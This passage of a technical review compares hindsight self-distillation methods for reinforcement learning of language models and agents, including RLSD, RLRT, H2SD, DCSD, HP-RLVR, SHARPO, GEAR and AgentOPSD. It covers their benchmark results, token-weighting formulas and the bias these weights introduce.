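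Hidden information cannot change the sign of a token's update in RLSD, but it can change the direction of the whole update, which is a weighted sum over many tokens. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that hidden information cannot leak into the student through the update's direction therefore holds only for individual tokens. RLSD gets stronger protection against leakage from adjusting only tokens the student wrote, whereas OPSD can also raise the probability of tokens that appear only in the self-teacher's predictions.

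They tested the method on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that accepts images as well as text, using five benchmarks of visual and mathematical reasoning:

| Method | What the self-teacher sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 51.49% |
| GRPO | – | 53.86% |
| OPSD | A verified worked solution | 52.49% |
| SDPO | A successful attempt | 52.74% |
| RLSD | The correct answer | 56.18% |

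RLSD beat GRPO on all five benchmarks, and after 200 steps it was also ahead of GRPO trained for 400. Adding OPSD's loss to GRPO's gave only 52.91%, so how the two signals are combined seems to matter. The comparison with OPSD and SDPO is less controlled because the methods saw different hidden information, and OPSD and SDPO used a learning rate ten times higher than the others, following their original papers.

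The weighting seems too weak to explain a gain of 2.3 points over GRPO. With λ = 0.5 and the clip at 0.8 and 1.2, it can change a token's credit by at most 10% in either direction, and the typical change is smaller because only about 3% to 6% of the weights reach the clip. λ then falls steadily to zero over the first 50 of the 200 steps, after which RLSD is the same as GRPO. The same doubt applies to AHEAD, which borrows this scheme for agents. A control with randomly shuffled weights would show whether the self-teacher's preferences are responsible for the gain, but Yang and colleagues do not report one.

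Other researchers have not found the same advantage in text-only reasoning. In the mathematics tests by Li, Cao and colleagues, RLSD scored 83.9% and GRPO 84.7%. Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *H2SD*, trained two models on logic puzzles and mathematics, and RLSD scored 0.8 and 2.1 points below GRPO. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, found that RLSD scored 2.0 to 2.9 points below GRPO on three models. These researchers were proposing competing methods and may have tuned RLSD less carefully than their own, but their results agree.

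### Reversing the self-teacher's preference

Kim and colleagues also tried the opposite weighting in RLRT (RLVR with Reversed Teacher), which appeared in May 2026. RLRT inverts RLSD's ratio, so in successful attempts it gives extra credit to tokens to which the self-teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does. Failed attempts receive ordinary GRPO credit. The reward therefore still determines whether each token is reinforced or discouraged.

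The reasoning is that a student that succeeds in its own way has nothing to gain from imitating another solution. If the student reached the right answer using a token that the self-teacher would not have predicted, that token may represent a new approach worth exploring. Kim and colleagues found that the student used "wait", "another" and "consider" more than the self-teacher predicted, while the self-teacher favored "conclude", "correct" and "final".

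The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. The first two models have had no instruction tuning, and the third starts with its thinking mode off.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.8% | 27.7% | 38.6% |
| GRPO | 31.7% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| SDPO | Collapsed early | Collapsed early | 39.5% |
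| RLSD | 28.8% | 33.2% | 67.8% |
| RLRT | 37.4% | 39.4% | 72.0% |

Favouring the self-teacher's choices gave worse results than GRPO, while favouring the student's gave better results. The gain ranged from 1.6 points on Qwen3-8B to 5.7 points on the 4-billion-parameter base model.

RLRT's success conflicts with the exact theory of hindsight credit. In that theory, the self-teacher disfavours only tokens that lower the chance of success, so RLRT would give extra credit to worse choices and weaken the preference for better ones. The self-teacher in these experiments seems to have behaved differently. It read one particular correct solution, so it may have disfavoured tokens for departing from that solution rather than for making success less likely.

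Another possibility is that RLRT helps by keeping the model's answers varied, even if it assigns credit less accurately. At positions where the trained and original models disagreed strongly, RLRT promoted tokens with an original probability below 0.001 to first choice more than ten times as often as GRPO or RLSD did. With up to 256 answers per problem, the 8-billion-parameter base model also solved more AIME problems when trained with RLRT than with two other methods that encourage exploration.

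The reversal works only on successful attempts. When Kim and colleagues also applied it to failed attempts, answers grew longer and more random until training collapsed around step 40.

### Good steps in failures and bad steps in successes

RLSD and RLRT both multiply the attempt's advantage by a positive number, which cannot change its sign. Methods that do this cannot discourage a bad step in a successful attempt or reinforce a good step in a failed one. Even a multiplier of zero would only remove the step's credit, not reverse it.

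The true advantages do not have this restriction. Li, Cao and colleagues point out that if each action has only one possible result, the advantages along an attempt add up to the final reward minus the chance of success at the start. In the failed purchase, the sum is +0.25 + 0.10 − 0.50 − 0.10 = −0.25, which is the final reward of 0 minus the initial chance of 0.25. Two of the four steps were good, even though the total had to be negative.

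As under GRPO, the wrong signs mainly add noise when good and bad outcomes both occur. But when all eight attempts fail, every token still gets zero credit, no matter what the self-teacher has learned from the failures.

H2SD (Hybrid Hindsight Self-Distillation), which Cai and colleagues published in July 2026, handles the two outcomes differently:

- In a successful attempt, the reward sets the direction and RLSD's weights adjust the size. The self-teacher reads the student's own correct answer with an instruction to rephrase it, then scores the original answer without writing a new one.
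- In a failed attempt, the student learns to match the self-teacher under reverse KL. The self-teacher reads a hint with the key steps and the final answer, which a stronger model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote in advance.

The self-teacher is a frozen copy of the model from before training. H2SD uses the kind of matching that Yang and colleagues warn about, but only on failures.

Cai and colleagues compared different ways of deciding whether to reinforce or discourage a token, keeping the model (Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct), data and other training settings fixed. The tasks included Calcudoku, a number puzzle with arithmetic constraints, and Arrow Maze, in which the model must fill a grid with arrows.

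| What trains on successes | What trains on failures | Sudoku | Calcudoku | Arrow Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 19.3% | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Weighted reward | Weighted reward | 55.0% | 43.2% | 15.6% |
| Self-teacher | Self-teacher | 42.5% | 28.7% | 18.5% |
| Self-teacher | Weighted reward | 13.4% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Reward without weights | Self-teacher | 60.8% | 40.0% | 20.2% |
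| Weighted reward (H2SD) | Self-teacher | 62.5% | 44.0% | 24.2% |

Using the reward for successes and the self-teacher for failures worked best on all three puzzles. Swapping them left the model worse than before training. The weights added 1.8 to 4.0 points to the version that used plain GRPO on successes, so on Sudoku most of the improvement came from the failures. At the start of training, 55.5% of the Sudoku groups contained no correct answer and would have given GRPO nothing to learn from. Under H2SD, this share fell below 20% within 100 steps.

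The instruction to rephrase causes part of the damage that the self-teacher does on successful attempts. When the self-teacher set the direction for every attempt, removing that instruction raised Calcudoku accuracy from 28.7% to 42.5%. When the reward set the direction, including the instruction raised Sudoku accuracy from 27.5% to 55.0%. Apparently, training the student to match a rephrasing changes answers that were already right, while using the rephrasing only to weight tokens leaves the student's solution in place.

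Across puzzles and mathematics, H2SD averaged 50.1% with this model and 36.5% with Qwen3-14B, compared with 36.6% and 27.2% for GRPO. In mathematics alone, it gained only 0.7 points with each model. The hints were essential. When the self-teacher saw only the finished grid after a failure, Sudoku accuracy was 20.9%, and when it saw another successful attempt by the student, accuracy was 46.4%. Some of H2SD's improvement therefore comes from a stronger model's knowledge. However, the hints alone do not explain the improvement, because OPSD, RLSD and SRPO had the same hints and did much worse overall.

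SRPO's results show that treating successes and failures differently is not enough either. Much like the method in the fifth row of the table, SRPO uses GRPO for successes and self-distillation for failures, but it reached only 18.6% on Sudoku. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% after training with SRPO, well below its score before training. SRPO's distillation differs from the fifth row's in its details, such as giving more weight to positions where the self-teacher is confident, and these details evidently matter a great deal.

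Liu, Zhang and colleagues make the opposite choice in SDPG, the method that accompanies their proof about reverse KL. They add self-distillation only to successful attempts, arguing that the self-teacher is more trustworthy when an automatic check has confirmed the answer. They report better results than GRPO and earlier self-distillation methods. SDPG keeps the reward for every attempt and adds the self-teacher's signal gradually, then reduces it towards the end of training. Its results therefore don't directly contradict those of the swapped version of H2SD, which replaced the reward on successes.

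### A direction for each step

Decoupled Credit Self-Distillation (DCSD), which Li, Cao and colleagues published in September 2026, can give different signs to different steps of the same attempt. It does not take the sign from the self-teacher. Instead it measures whether each step made the student more confident of the correct answer:

1. After the student finishes, DCSD divides the attempt into steps at points where the model's internal activations change sharply.
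2. At each boundary, it adds a short prompt asking for the final answer immediately. It then scores the correct answer and a fixed set of alternatives, which includes the answer the student eventually gave. The student does not write any further reasoning.
3. It calculates the belief margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus the logarithm of the alternatives' combined probability.
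4. If a step raises or lowers the margin by more than a threshold, the direction of that change becomes the direction of the step's credit. Otherwise the step keeps the sign of the attempt's advantage.

A separate measure, based on how much new information the activations contain, sets the size of the step's credit. The self-teacher only divides this credit among the step's tokens, so it cannot change the credit's direction or total.

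The belief margin is the log-odds of the correct answer against the alternatives. If those odds equalled the odds of eventual success, the change in the margin over a step would have the same sign as the step's advantage. Because the two can differ, DCSD overrides the attempt's sign only when the margin changes by a large amount. In mathematics, a step must raise it by at least 5 or lower it by at least 3. A rise of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148, enough to raise the correct answer's probability from 1% to 60%, and a fall of 3 lowers it from 50% to about 5%. DCSD therefore overrides the sign for only about 6% of tokens.

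Li, Cao and colleagues prove that these overrides are correct whenever the probe's error is smaller than both thresholds, but they do not measure that error during training. The error could be large for preparatory steps. For example, setting up the right equation may greatly improve the model's chance of solving a problem without making it any better at guessing the answer immediately. The step would then keep the attempt's sign, as it would under RLSD.

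The tests used Qwen3-4B for six mathematics benchmarks and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct for the same five visual benchmarks as Yang and colleagues. These are averages weighted by the number of questions, which is why the visual scores differ from those in the RLSD table:

| Method | Mathematics | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 81.40% | 53.43% |
| GRPO | 84.70% | 55.49% |
| OPSD | 80.11% | 54.13% |
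| RLSD | 83.86% | 58.19% |
| DCSD | 88.56% | 61.14% |

DCSD improved on the untrained models by 7.16 and 7.71 points. The 8.45 and 7.01 points given in the abstract are DCSD's leads over OPSD. For visual reasoning, Li, Cao and colleagues trained only DCSD and copied the other scores from Yang and colleagues. DCSD's largest gain on these tasks was on WeMath, where it scored 67.1% and RLSD scored 58.0%. On ZeroBench, DCSD was 4.2 points behind.

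DCSD's lead in mathematics is also less certain than it looks. MATH500 supplies about three-quarters of the questions, and DCSD scores 96.0% on it in the main comparison, which averages four answers per problem, but 93.6% in a second comparison, which counts one answer per problem. Using the lower score would reduce DCSD's overall lead over GRPO from 3.9 points to about 2.0.

It is also unclear how much the step-level signs contribute, because no comparison uses DCSD's credit sizes while always keeping the attempt's sign. DCSD changes the size of the credit for nearly every token, but changes its direction for about one in seventeen. Li, Cao and colleagues chose two worked examples to illustrate the method's intended effect. After OPSD training, the model given the correct answer slightly favoured a wrong simplification of an angle and disfavoured a correct calculation with complex numbers.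 After DCSD training, both preferences were reversed. Because the examples were selected to show this contrast, they do not show how often it occurs.

With the extra analysis, a training step takes about 36% more compute than in GRPO. DCSD also multiplies each step's credit by the absolute value of the attempt's advantage, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, even if the probe finds useful steps.

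A more basic limitation for agents is that the probe requires a known answer that can be written down and scored. Competition mathematics provides one, but in a WebShop task several products may meet the request, and in customer service success depends on the final contents of a database. The natural substitute would be to ask the model at each turn how likely it is to succeed, but that is an estimate of V, which DCSD is designed to avoid estimating directly.

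## How large should each token's update be, and should tokens be scored singly or in groups?

Consider three tokens from a failed attempt with an advantage of −1. Their likelihood gaps are +0.4, 0 and −0.7, so the self-teacher finds the first token more likely than the student did and the third less likely. Each training rule turns these gaps into different credits:

| Rule | Gap +0.4 | Gap 0 | Gap −0.7 |
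|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Self-distillation | +0.4 | 0 | −0.7 |
| RLSD at full strength | −0.8 | −1 | −1.2 |
| SHARPO, one segment | −1.05 | −1.05 | −1.05 |

Self-distillation with reverse KL uses each token's gap as its credit, while RLSD takes the credit's sign from the reward, which is negative here. At full strength (λ = 1), RLSD's weights are e^(−0.4) = 0.67 for the first token and e^0.7 = 2.01 for the third, and clipping changes them to 0.8 and 1.2. Yang and colleagues started their experiments at half strength, which would give the three tokens credits of −0.9, −1 and −1.1. SHARPO averages the three gaps to −0.1 and gives every token the same credit. The first token therefore gets a slightly larger penalty than under GRPO, although the self-teacher favoured it.

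### Why the weights need limits

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the self-teacher gives it 0.001, RLSD's weight in a failed attempt would be 500 without clipping. That one token would count as much as hundreds of others, even if the self-teacher only preferred a different wording. Large credits also tend to cluster where the model is uncertain. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) reports that the least certain tenth of tokens held 57% to 71% of the total absolute credit.

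The limits cost some precision. With a band of 0.2, RLSD gives the same weight of 1.2 to every token in a failed attempt whose gap is below −0.18, so it treats gaps of −0.7 and −6.2 alike. SHARPO uses a smoother function:

w = clip( 2σ(sign(A) × gap), 0.8, 1.2 ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 gives a weight of 1, and the weight reaches its limits at gaps of about ±0.41.

GRPO and the methods built on it also clip the ratio r of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability when the agent wrote it. Each token contributes min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A) to the objective. If A is negative, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. The hindsight weight therefore determines the strength of a token's update until this clip stops it.

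### One attempt per task

Hindsight-Privileged RLVR (HP-RLVR), published in October 2026, uses hindsight to set the size of the credit but does not compare several attempts at a task. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, describe these steps:

1. The agent makes one attempt at each task and receives a reward R between 0 and 1.
2. The method subtracts a baseline b, the average reward of all attempts that finished before the current batch.
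3. The model that wrote the attempt gives its next-token probabilities at each position twice. The first set, p, uses the original context. The second, q, uses a hindsight context with the later part of the same attempt and a short statement of the outcome. For an agent, this context leaves out the environment's immediate response, which could reveal the action.
4. The token's weight w is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, divided by ln 2. Its credit is (R − b) × w.

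The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set of probabilities with their average, m = (p + q) / 2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

It is 0 when p and q are identical and ln 2 when no token is possible under both, so w lies between 0 and 1.

Moderate changes in probability produce small weights. In the earlier two-action example, learning that the attempt succeeded shifts the probabilities from 50/50 to 75/25. The average is 62.5/37.5, and the two KL terms are 0.0323 and 0.0354. The divergence is their mean, 0.0338, and dividing it by its maximum, ln 2 = 0.693, gives a weight of 0.049. Choosing *a* instead of *b* triples the chance of success, yet the decision receives only 5% of the full credit.

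Small weights need not slow training, because the Adam optimiser used by Chen and colleagues largely cancels shrinkage that affects all gradients equally, though differences between tokens remain. A shift from 50/50 to 75/25 gets a weight of 0.049, while a shift half as large, from 50/50 to 62.5/37.5, gets 0.011, less than a quarter as much. HP-RLVR therefore concentrates credit on the few positions where hindsight changes the prediction most.

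The weight is also unsigned, since it measures how much hindsight changes the whole set of probabilities, not whether hindsight favours the token the agent wrote. If one attempt succeeds with token a and another with token b, and the hindsight text is the same, HP-RLVR reinforces both choices equally, whereas RLSD would give b less credit.

Because the method fixes the baseline b before the attempt begins, subtracting it does not change the average of the unweighted update. But b, the average past reward, is the same for every task. If b is 0.4, nearly every attempt at a very hard task gets negative credit and nearly every attempt at a very easy one gets positive credit. GRPO's group mean, by contrast, adjusts to each task's difficulty. The baseline also lags behind an improving agent, since it still includes the failures from early in training.

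### Faster training, mixed accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared HP-RLVR with GRPO, which made eight attempts per task, over 100 training steps on three sizes of Qwen3:

| Task | Model | GRPO | HP-RLVR | GRPO's time ÷ HP-RLVR's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.7B | 37.8% | 38.9% | 0.66 |
| Mathematics | 4B | 60.1% | 62.3% | 1.40 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 63.1% | 65.7% | 1.21 |
| Code | 1.7B | 25.8% | 25.1% | 1.48 |
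| Code | 4B | 37.3% | 37.2% | 1.45 |
| Code | 8B | 40.7% | 38.9% | 1.46 |
| ALFWorld | 1.7B | 38.7% | 30.6% | 3.23 |
| ALFWorld | 4B | 68.2% | 61.7% | 3.13 |
| ALFWorld | 8B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.30 |

On ALFWorld, the largest model took 24.5 hours to train with HP-RLVR and 56.5 hours with GRPO. This speedup is well below eightfold, partly because hindsight scoring takes time. With the smallest model on mathematics, HP-RLVR was slower than GRPO. Not all the timings are directly comparable, because the 4B mathematics runs used 32 tasks per step for HP-RLVR and 16 for GRPO, and the 1.7B ALFWorld time for HP-RLVR includes a restart.

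HP-RLVR was more accurate on mathematics at every model size, and GRPO was more accurate on code and ALFWorld. For agents, HP-RLVR's success rate was 2.9 to 8.1 points lower than GRPO's, but its training used far fewer resources. Each result comes from a single random seed and is the best of four checkpoints, chosen by their test scores. The mathematics runs limited answers to 1,024 tokens in training but allowed 38,912 in testing. In the 4B GRPO run, about 42% of training answers reached the limit, so the comparison may partly reflect how each method handles unfinished answers.

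Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments lack a control in which every weight equals 1. That control would be REINFORCE with a historical baseline, which can also learn from one attempt per task. On ALFWorld, 43% to 49% of GRPO's logged gradients were zero, compared with none of HP-RLVR's, but the baseline alone could explain this difference. The control would also train faster than HP-RLVR because it needs no hindsight scoring. The results therefore show that one attempt per task can work, but not that the hindsight weights helped.

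*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) reports a more informative control for a related method, MRTPO, which trains a model on several rewards at once, such as whether a database query has the right format, runs without errors and returns the right result. For each reward, MRTPO measures how much the information used to check it changes the model's predictions. It takes the square root of this change, expressed as a normalised divergence, which would turn 0.049 into 0.22. It then scales the resulting weights to average 1 over the response.

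On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 73.2% accuracy with these weights and 71.6% with uniform credit. When the researchers shuffled the same weights among the tokens of each response, accuracy fell to 71.0%, so the gain depended on which tokens received the extra credit. This supports weighting by divergence in general, but each task required only a single response, and the added information was often much more specific than whether the response succeeded or failed.

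### Averaging over a segment

Single tokens are often awkward to score for an agent, because the environment responds to complete commands and one token's gap may reflect a choice of wording. Du and colleagues therefore designed SHARPO to score segments, such as a passage of reasoning or a command. The self-teacher receives the agent's messages from a successful attempt in the same group. SHARPO then averages the gaps of the tokens in a segment before calculating the weight.

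Averaging the gaps across a segment lets opposing preferences about wording cancel out, but it can hide a decisive token. Suppose the token "8" in the failed purchase has a gap of −1.79 and the other tokens in its segment have gaps of 0. The average is −0.22 and the weight is 1.11 if the segment is an eight-token command, but −0.009 and 1.004 if it is a 200-token passage of reasoning.

Because every token in a segment receives the segment's credit, a long segment would have more total influence than a short one. SHARPO compensates with a length factor, ρ, which is the attempt's average segment length divided by this segment's length, limited to between 0.25 and 4. The final credit is

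A × [1 + λ(ρ × w − 1)]

with λ set to 0.2 or 0.05 in the experiments.

The length factor ρ can matter more than hindsight. In an attempt with 90 tokens of reasoning and a 10-token command, the average length of the two parts is 50, so the command's ρ would be 5, which the limit reduces to 4. With λ = 0.2 and a neutral hindsight weight, the command gets 1.6 times its GRPO credit. If the attempt failed, hindsight can only move this multiplier between 1.44, for the most favourable weight, and 1.76, for the least favourable. Even a useful command in that attempt therefore gets a penalty at least 44% larger than under GRPO.

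Du and colleagues prove that ideal hindsight never increases the conflict between a segment's credit and its true advantage. The proof compares SHARPO with a version that keeps the length adjustment but removes hindsight, so it does not rule out this larger penalty. They also do not report a run with the length adjustment alone, which would separate its effect from that of hindsight.

### Letting the model's predictions set the boundaries

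*GEAR* (May 2026) does not decide in advance which tokens to score together. Li, Huang and colleagues noticed that the self-teacher, which is given the correct answer, often differed sharply from the student at words such as "So", "But" and "Therefore", where the reasoning changes course. The two could differ little on the tokens that followed, even if those tokens continued the same mistake.

GEAR reverses the sign of each likelihood gap, so that a high value means the self-teacher disfavours the token, and rescales the values to between 0 and 1 within the attempt. A token with a value above 0.1 starts a span, which ends when the student's entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) rises above 1.5 times its level at the start of the span. Every token in the span takes the first token's value, while tokens outside spans keep their own. GEAR then multiplies each token's advantage by 0.9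 + 0.2d in a failed attempt and by 1.1 − 0.2d in a successful one, where d is the token's value.

Suppose the token with the gap of −0.7 opens a span and has the highest value in the attempt. It and every later token in the span then each get a credit of −1.10. This extends the penalty to the consequences of a mistake, but it also makes the whole span's credit depend on one token. If the self-teacher penalized "But" only as a word choice, a sound argument after it gets the same extra penalty.

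With a 4-billion-parameter model, GEAR scored 73.9% on mathematics problems like those in training, compared with 67.6% for GRPO. Scoring each token separately gave 68.3%, and scoring segments divided at tool calls gave 68.2%. But the tool-call version is a weak test of fixed units, because it gave each segment the value of its first token, which is unlikely to be the decisive one. Giving each segment an average value, as SHARPO does, would be a fairer comparison.

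The result also depended heavily on GEAR's settings. Raising the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 1.7 lowered the score to 69.3%, and raising the threshold for opening a span from 0.1 to 0.2 had the same effect. Tripling the strength of the weights lowered it only to 72.4%. Span boundaries may really have this large an effect, but the ablation includes no measure of variation between runs, so part of the pattern may be chance.

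### Updating a belief after every turn

SHARPO and GEAR score each unit without tracking how the attempt was going. *AgentOPSD* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) maintains an estimate of the chance of success and gives more credit to turns that move this estimate toward the final outcome. Its self-teacher takes a general written skill for the task as input.

The estimate B starts at the group's success rate. After each turn, AgentOPSD adds up the gaps of the turn's tokens to get the evidence e, and updates a running total:

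c = 0.95 × previous c + e

log-odds of B = log-odds of the group's success rate + c

The table applies this to the failed purchase, with exact gaps for the first three turns. The exact gap for buying the wrong size is minus infinity, so the example assumes the self-teacher cuts that action's probability to a tenth.

| Action | Evidence e | B after the turn | Change in B | True advantage | Final credit |
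|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the sneakers | +0.69 | 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.25 | −0.52 |
| Open the right product | +0.18 | 0.44 | +0.04 | +0.10 | −0.55 |
| Select size 8 | −1.79 | 0.11 | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.64 |
| Buy | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.59 |

The gap alone would make buying look worse than selecting size 8. The change in B correctly assigns most of the blame to selecting the size, because the attempt was already likely to fail when the agent clicked "Buy".

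AgentOPSD reverses the sign of the changes if the attempt failed, then standardises them within the attempt to get a score z for each turn. It computes a weight of 1 + 0.2z, clips it to between 0.8 and 1.2, averages it with 1, and multiplies the result by the GRPO advantage of −0.58. The good search still gets a penalty, as it does under RLSD.

Adding up the gaps is correct in principle, because a message's hindsight ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, but it also adds up small errors. If a turn has 300 tokens with an average error of +0.05, the total error is 15, which pushes B close to 1. Later turns then barely change B, even if they are important.

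The update is also approximate. An exact change in log-odds compares the action's probability given success with its probability given failure, but AgentOPSD replaces the second with the action's probability under the student's usual behaviour. Wang and colleagues show that the two calculations agree when success is rare. For the search, the exact change is +1.10 instead of +0.69, which would raise B to the true value of 0.50. Wang and colleagues also assume that a model given a general skill behaves like one told that the attempt succeeded.

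In ALFWorld tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, AgentOPSD succeeded on 89.1% of tasks. Updating the estimate after every token gave 85.9%, and using each turn's gap instead of the change in B gave 82.8%. These differences fit the argument for turns and running estimates, but they amount to four and eight tasks if the test used the usual 128 tasks. Training noise could also produce gaps this large, since Du and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.8 points between three GRPO runs on ALFWorld.

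With a 3-billion-parameter model, most of AgentOPSD's apparent gain over GRPO on search-based questions came from something other than the turn weights. When the weighting strength λ is 0.01, AgentOPSD can change a token's credit by at most 0.2%, so it should perform like GRPO. But it scored 45.4% at that setting, compared with 46.7% at the normal λ of 0.5 and 36.4% for the GRPO baseline.

### Long attempts and short attempts

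The training method must also specify how to combine attempts of different lengths. Suppose a group contains two successes of 1,000 tokens each, with advantages of +1, and two failures of 3,000 tokens each, with advantages of −1. If the method averages over all 8,000 tokens, the failures get three times the weight of the successes and the mean credit is −0.5. *EviRover* (2026) warns that this imbalance is common for agents, since repeated searches and failed actions make attempts longer, and that a few very long attempts can dominate an update.

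HP-RLVR and AgentOPSD instead average within each attempt first, which gives every attempt equal influence. As a result, each token in a 3,000-token failure receives only a third of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token failure. The exact policy gradient sums over tokens without dividing by the attempt's length, so averaging over all tokens at once follows it more closely. Giving each attempt equal influence is a way to make training steadier, but it introduces some bias.

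### The same signs but a different gradient

Reweighting creates a similar bias. SHARPO, GEAR and AgentOPSD, like RLSD, use weights that are always positive, so they keep the sign of each token's update but can still change the direction of the summed update.

In the same three-token example, a small increase in one of the model's parameters might change the tokens' log-probabilities at rates of +1.0, 0 and −0.9. GRPO's credits of −1 then give a total of −1.0 + 0.9 = −0.1, so training lowers the parameter. RLSD's credits are also all negative, but they give −0.8 + 1.08 = +0.28, so training raises it.

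This can do harm because the differences may not average out over many attempts. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between an action that succeeds 52% of the time and one that succeeds 48% of the time. With a baseline of 0.5, a success receives credit of +0.5 and a failure −0.5. Uniform credit then averages +0.02 for the better action and −0.02 for the worse one, which are their true advantages.

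If the self-teacher wrongly prefers the worse action strongly enough for RLSD's weights to reach their limits, the better action's successes get a weight of 0.8 and its failures get 1.2. Its average credit is then 0.52 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.08, while the worse action averages +0.08. Training therefore favours the wrong action, even though every success still earns positive credit and every failure negative credit. At half strength, with weights of 0.9 and 1.1, the averages are still reversed, at −0.03 and +0.03.

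Even with an exact self-teacher, full-strength RLSD changes the relative size of updates across decisions. In the earlier example with success rates of 60% and 20%, it turns the true advantages of +0.20 and −0.20 into +0.30 and −0.29. For the 52% and 48% actions, it roughly doubles the advantages. It keeps the correct signs in both cases but amplifies the smaller advantages by a larger factor.

*CreditFilter* (2026) expresses the exact gradient as a sum in which each token's multiplier is the change it makes to the expected reward. Uniform credit has the same average. A weight based only on the text before a token preserves the direction of the update at each decision, because it scales the average credit of every possible token equally. Hindsight weights also depend on the chosen token and on what happened later, so errors in credit may not cancel. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that HP-RLVR's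 historical baseline is harmless in the unweighted update, but that the proof no longer holds once the weights depend on the attempt.

### When the bias may be worth it

A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one if it is much less noisy. *ARCA* (2026) interprets token weights this way, as a means of controlling variance, and does not claim a new guarantee that training will converge.

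For the action with a 60% success rate, uniform credit is +0.6 after a success and −0.4 after a failure. The expected value is the correct +0.20, but a single estimate has a variance of 0.24, so the expected squared error of their average over n attempts is 0.24 / n. A hypothetical method that always gives +0.15 is biased, with a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. It is still more accurate than uniform credit until about 96 attempts have taken that action in that state, which is far more than a group of eight provides.

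The comparison is less favourable if the self-teacher makes the same mistake across many tasks. Random errors average out over training, but a consistent preference for the wrong kind of action keeps pushing the model in the same direction. Bias is therefore easier to justify early in training, for decisions that rarely recur, and when the self-teacher's errors vary by task. RLSD fades out the hindsight weights early in training, which fits this reasoning.

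The reduction in noise must also be large enough to outweigh the bias. Multiplying a token's credit by 0.9 lowers its variance by only 19%, so weights within 10% of 1 can reduce training noise only slightly. HP-RLVR can reduce the credit of irrelevant tokens almost to zero, which could remove far more noise, but it can also remove nearly all the credit from a decisive token whose importance the self-teacher fails to recognise.

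## Does a hindsight score track an action's real contribution to success?

The theory of hindsight credit uses the probability of an action among the policy's own successful attempts. Training methods instead measure how a model's predictions change when its prompt contains extra text, and the two quantities can differ.

Suppose a model has written a doubtful step in a mathematics problem. If it continues without checking, it solves the problem 60% of the time. If it writes "wait" and checks the step, it succeeds 80% of the time. It does each half the time, so V is 0.70 and the exact likelihood gap for "wait" is ln(0.80 / 0.70) = +0.13. A self-teacher with the worked solution in its prompt has little need to check, so it may give "wait" a lower probability than the student does, which would make its gap negative. The signs can differ because the self-teacher's probabilities describe what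 a model would write with the solution, whereas Q depends on what the student can do without it.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a self-teacher can always succeed and still fail to improve the student. In its example, a response is a series of coin flips and succeeds if they all match. The self-teacher reads the student's finished attempt and predicts that attempt's last flip at every position, so it would always succeed if it wrote its own response. But the student cannot know its last flip in advance. Averaged over attempts, the self-teacher gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. The student already does the same, so training does not change it. An exact hindsight score would instead favour repeating the earlier flips.

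### Chance-level scores on AIME

*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, an August 2026 study from Salesforce AI Research, tests whether hindsight scores distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics and evaluated it on AIME 2025. For each finished solution, another model, gpt-5.6-luna, wrote one helpful explanation and one that was plausible but wrong. A token's score was its log-probability with the helpful explanation in the prompt minus its log-probability with the wrong one. This subtraction imitates the comparison between success and failure that gives the exact change in the log-odds of success.

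The researchers averaged the token scores over each solution and calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one. The AUC was 0.505 (95% confidence interval 0.483 to 0.524), where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adjusting for length lowered it to 0.474, slightly in favour of incorrect solutions. In a small pilot, an external model given the same inputs picked the better solution in 51 of 54 valid comparisons, so the inputs evidently contained useful information that the token scores did not capture.

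This may be partly due to how the two explanations were worded. The helpful one had some of the numbers hidden and often included formatting advice, while the wrong one gave explicit values, so the score could reflect those differences as well as the mathematics.

A simpler score, comparing the helpful context with the student's original context, also failed. It averaged −0.033 per token in correct solutions and −0.050 in incorrect ones. With exact hindsight probabilities, the token scores in a correct solution would add up to ln(1 / V), where V is the chance of success at the start. For a problem the model solves a quarter of the time, every correct solution would total +1.39. But in a separate check of saved solutions, more than 99% of the correct ones had a negative total. Some of this shortfall may come from scoring with a frozen or earlier version of the model, since text from one version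 tends to be less probable under another.

Another possible problem is that the feedback describes the very solution it helps to score. A critic that endorsed whatever the student wrote would make every solution look good. The researchers therefore also scored solutions with feedback on a different attempt at the same problem:

| Feedback | AUC over all solutions | AUC within the same problem |
|---|---|---|
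| On the same attempt | 0.588 | 0.609 |
| On another attempt, with some values hidden | 0.512 | 0.516 |
| On another attempt, contrasting correct and incorrect facts | 0.416 | 0.587 |

Using feedback on another attempt removes the circularity, but neither version reliably distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. The last version scored incorrect solutions higher overall, but correct ones higher among solutions to the same problem.

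### Training on those scores

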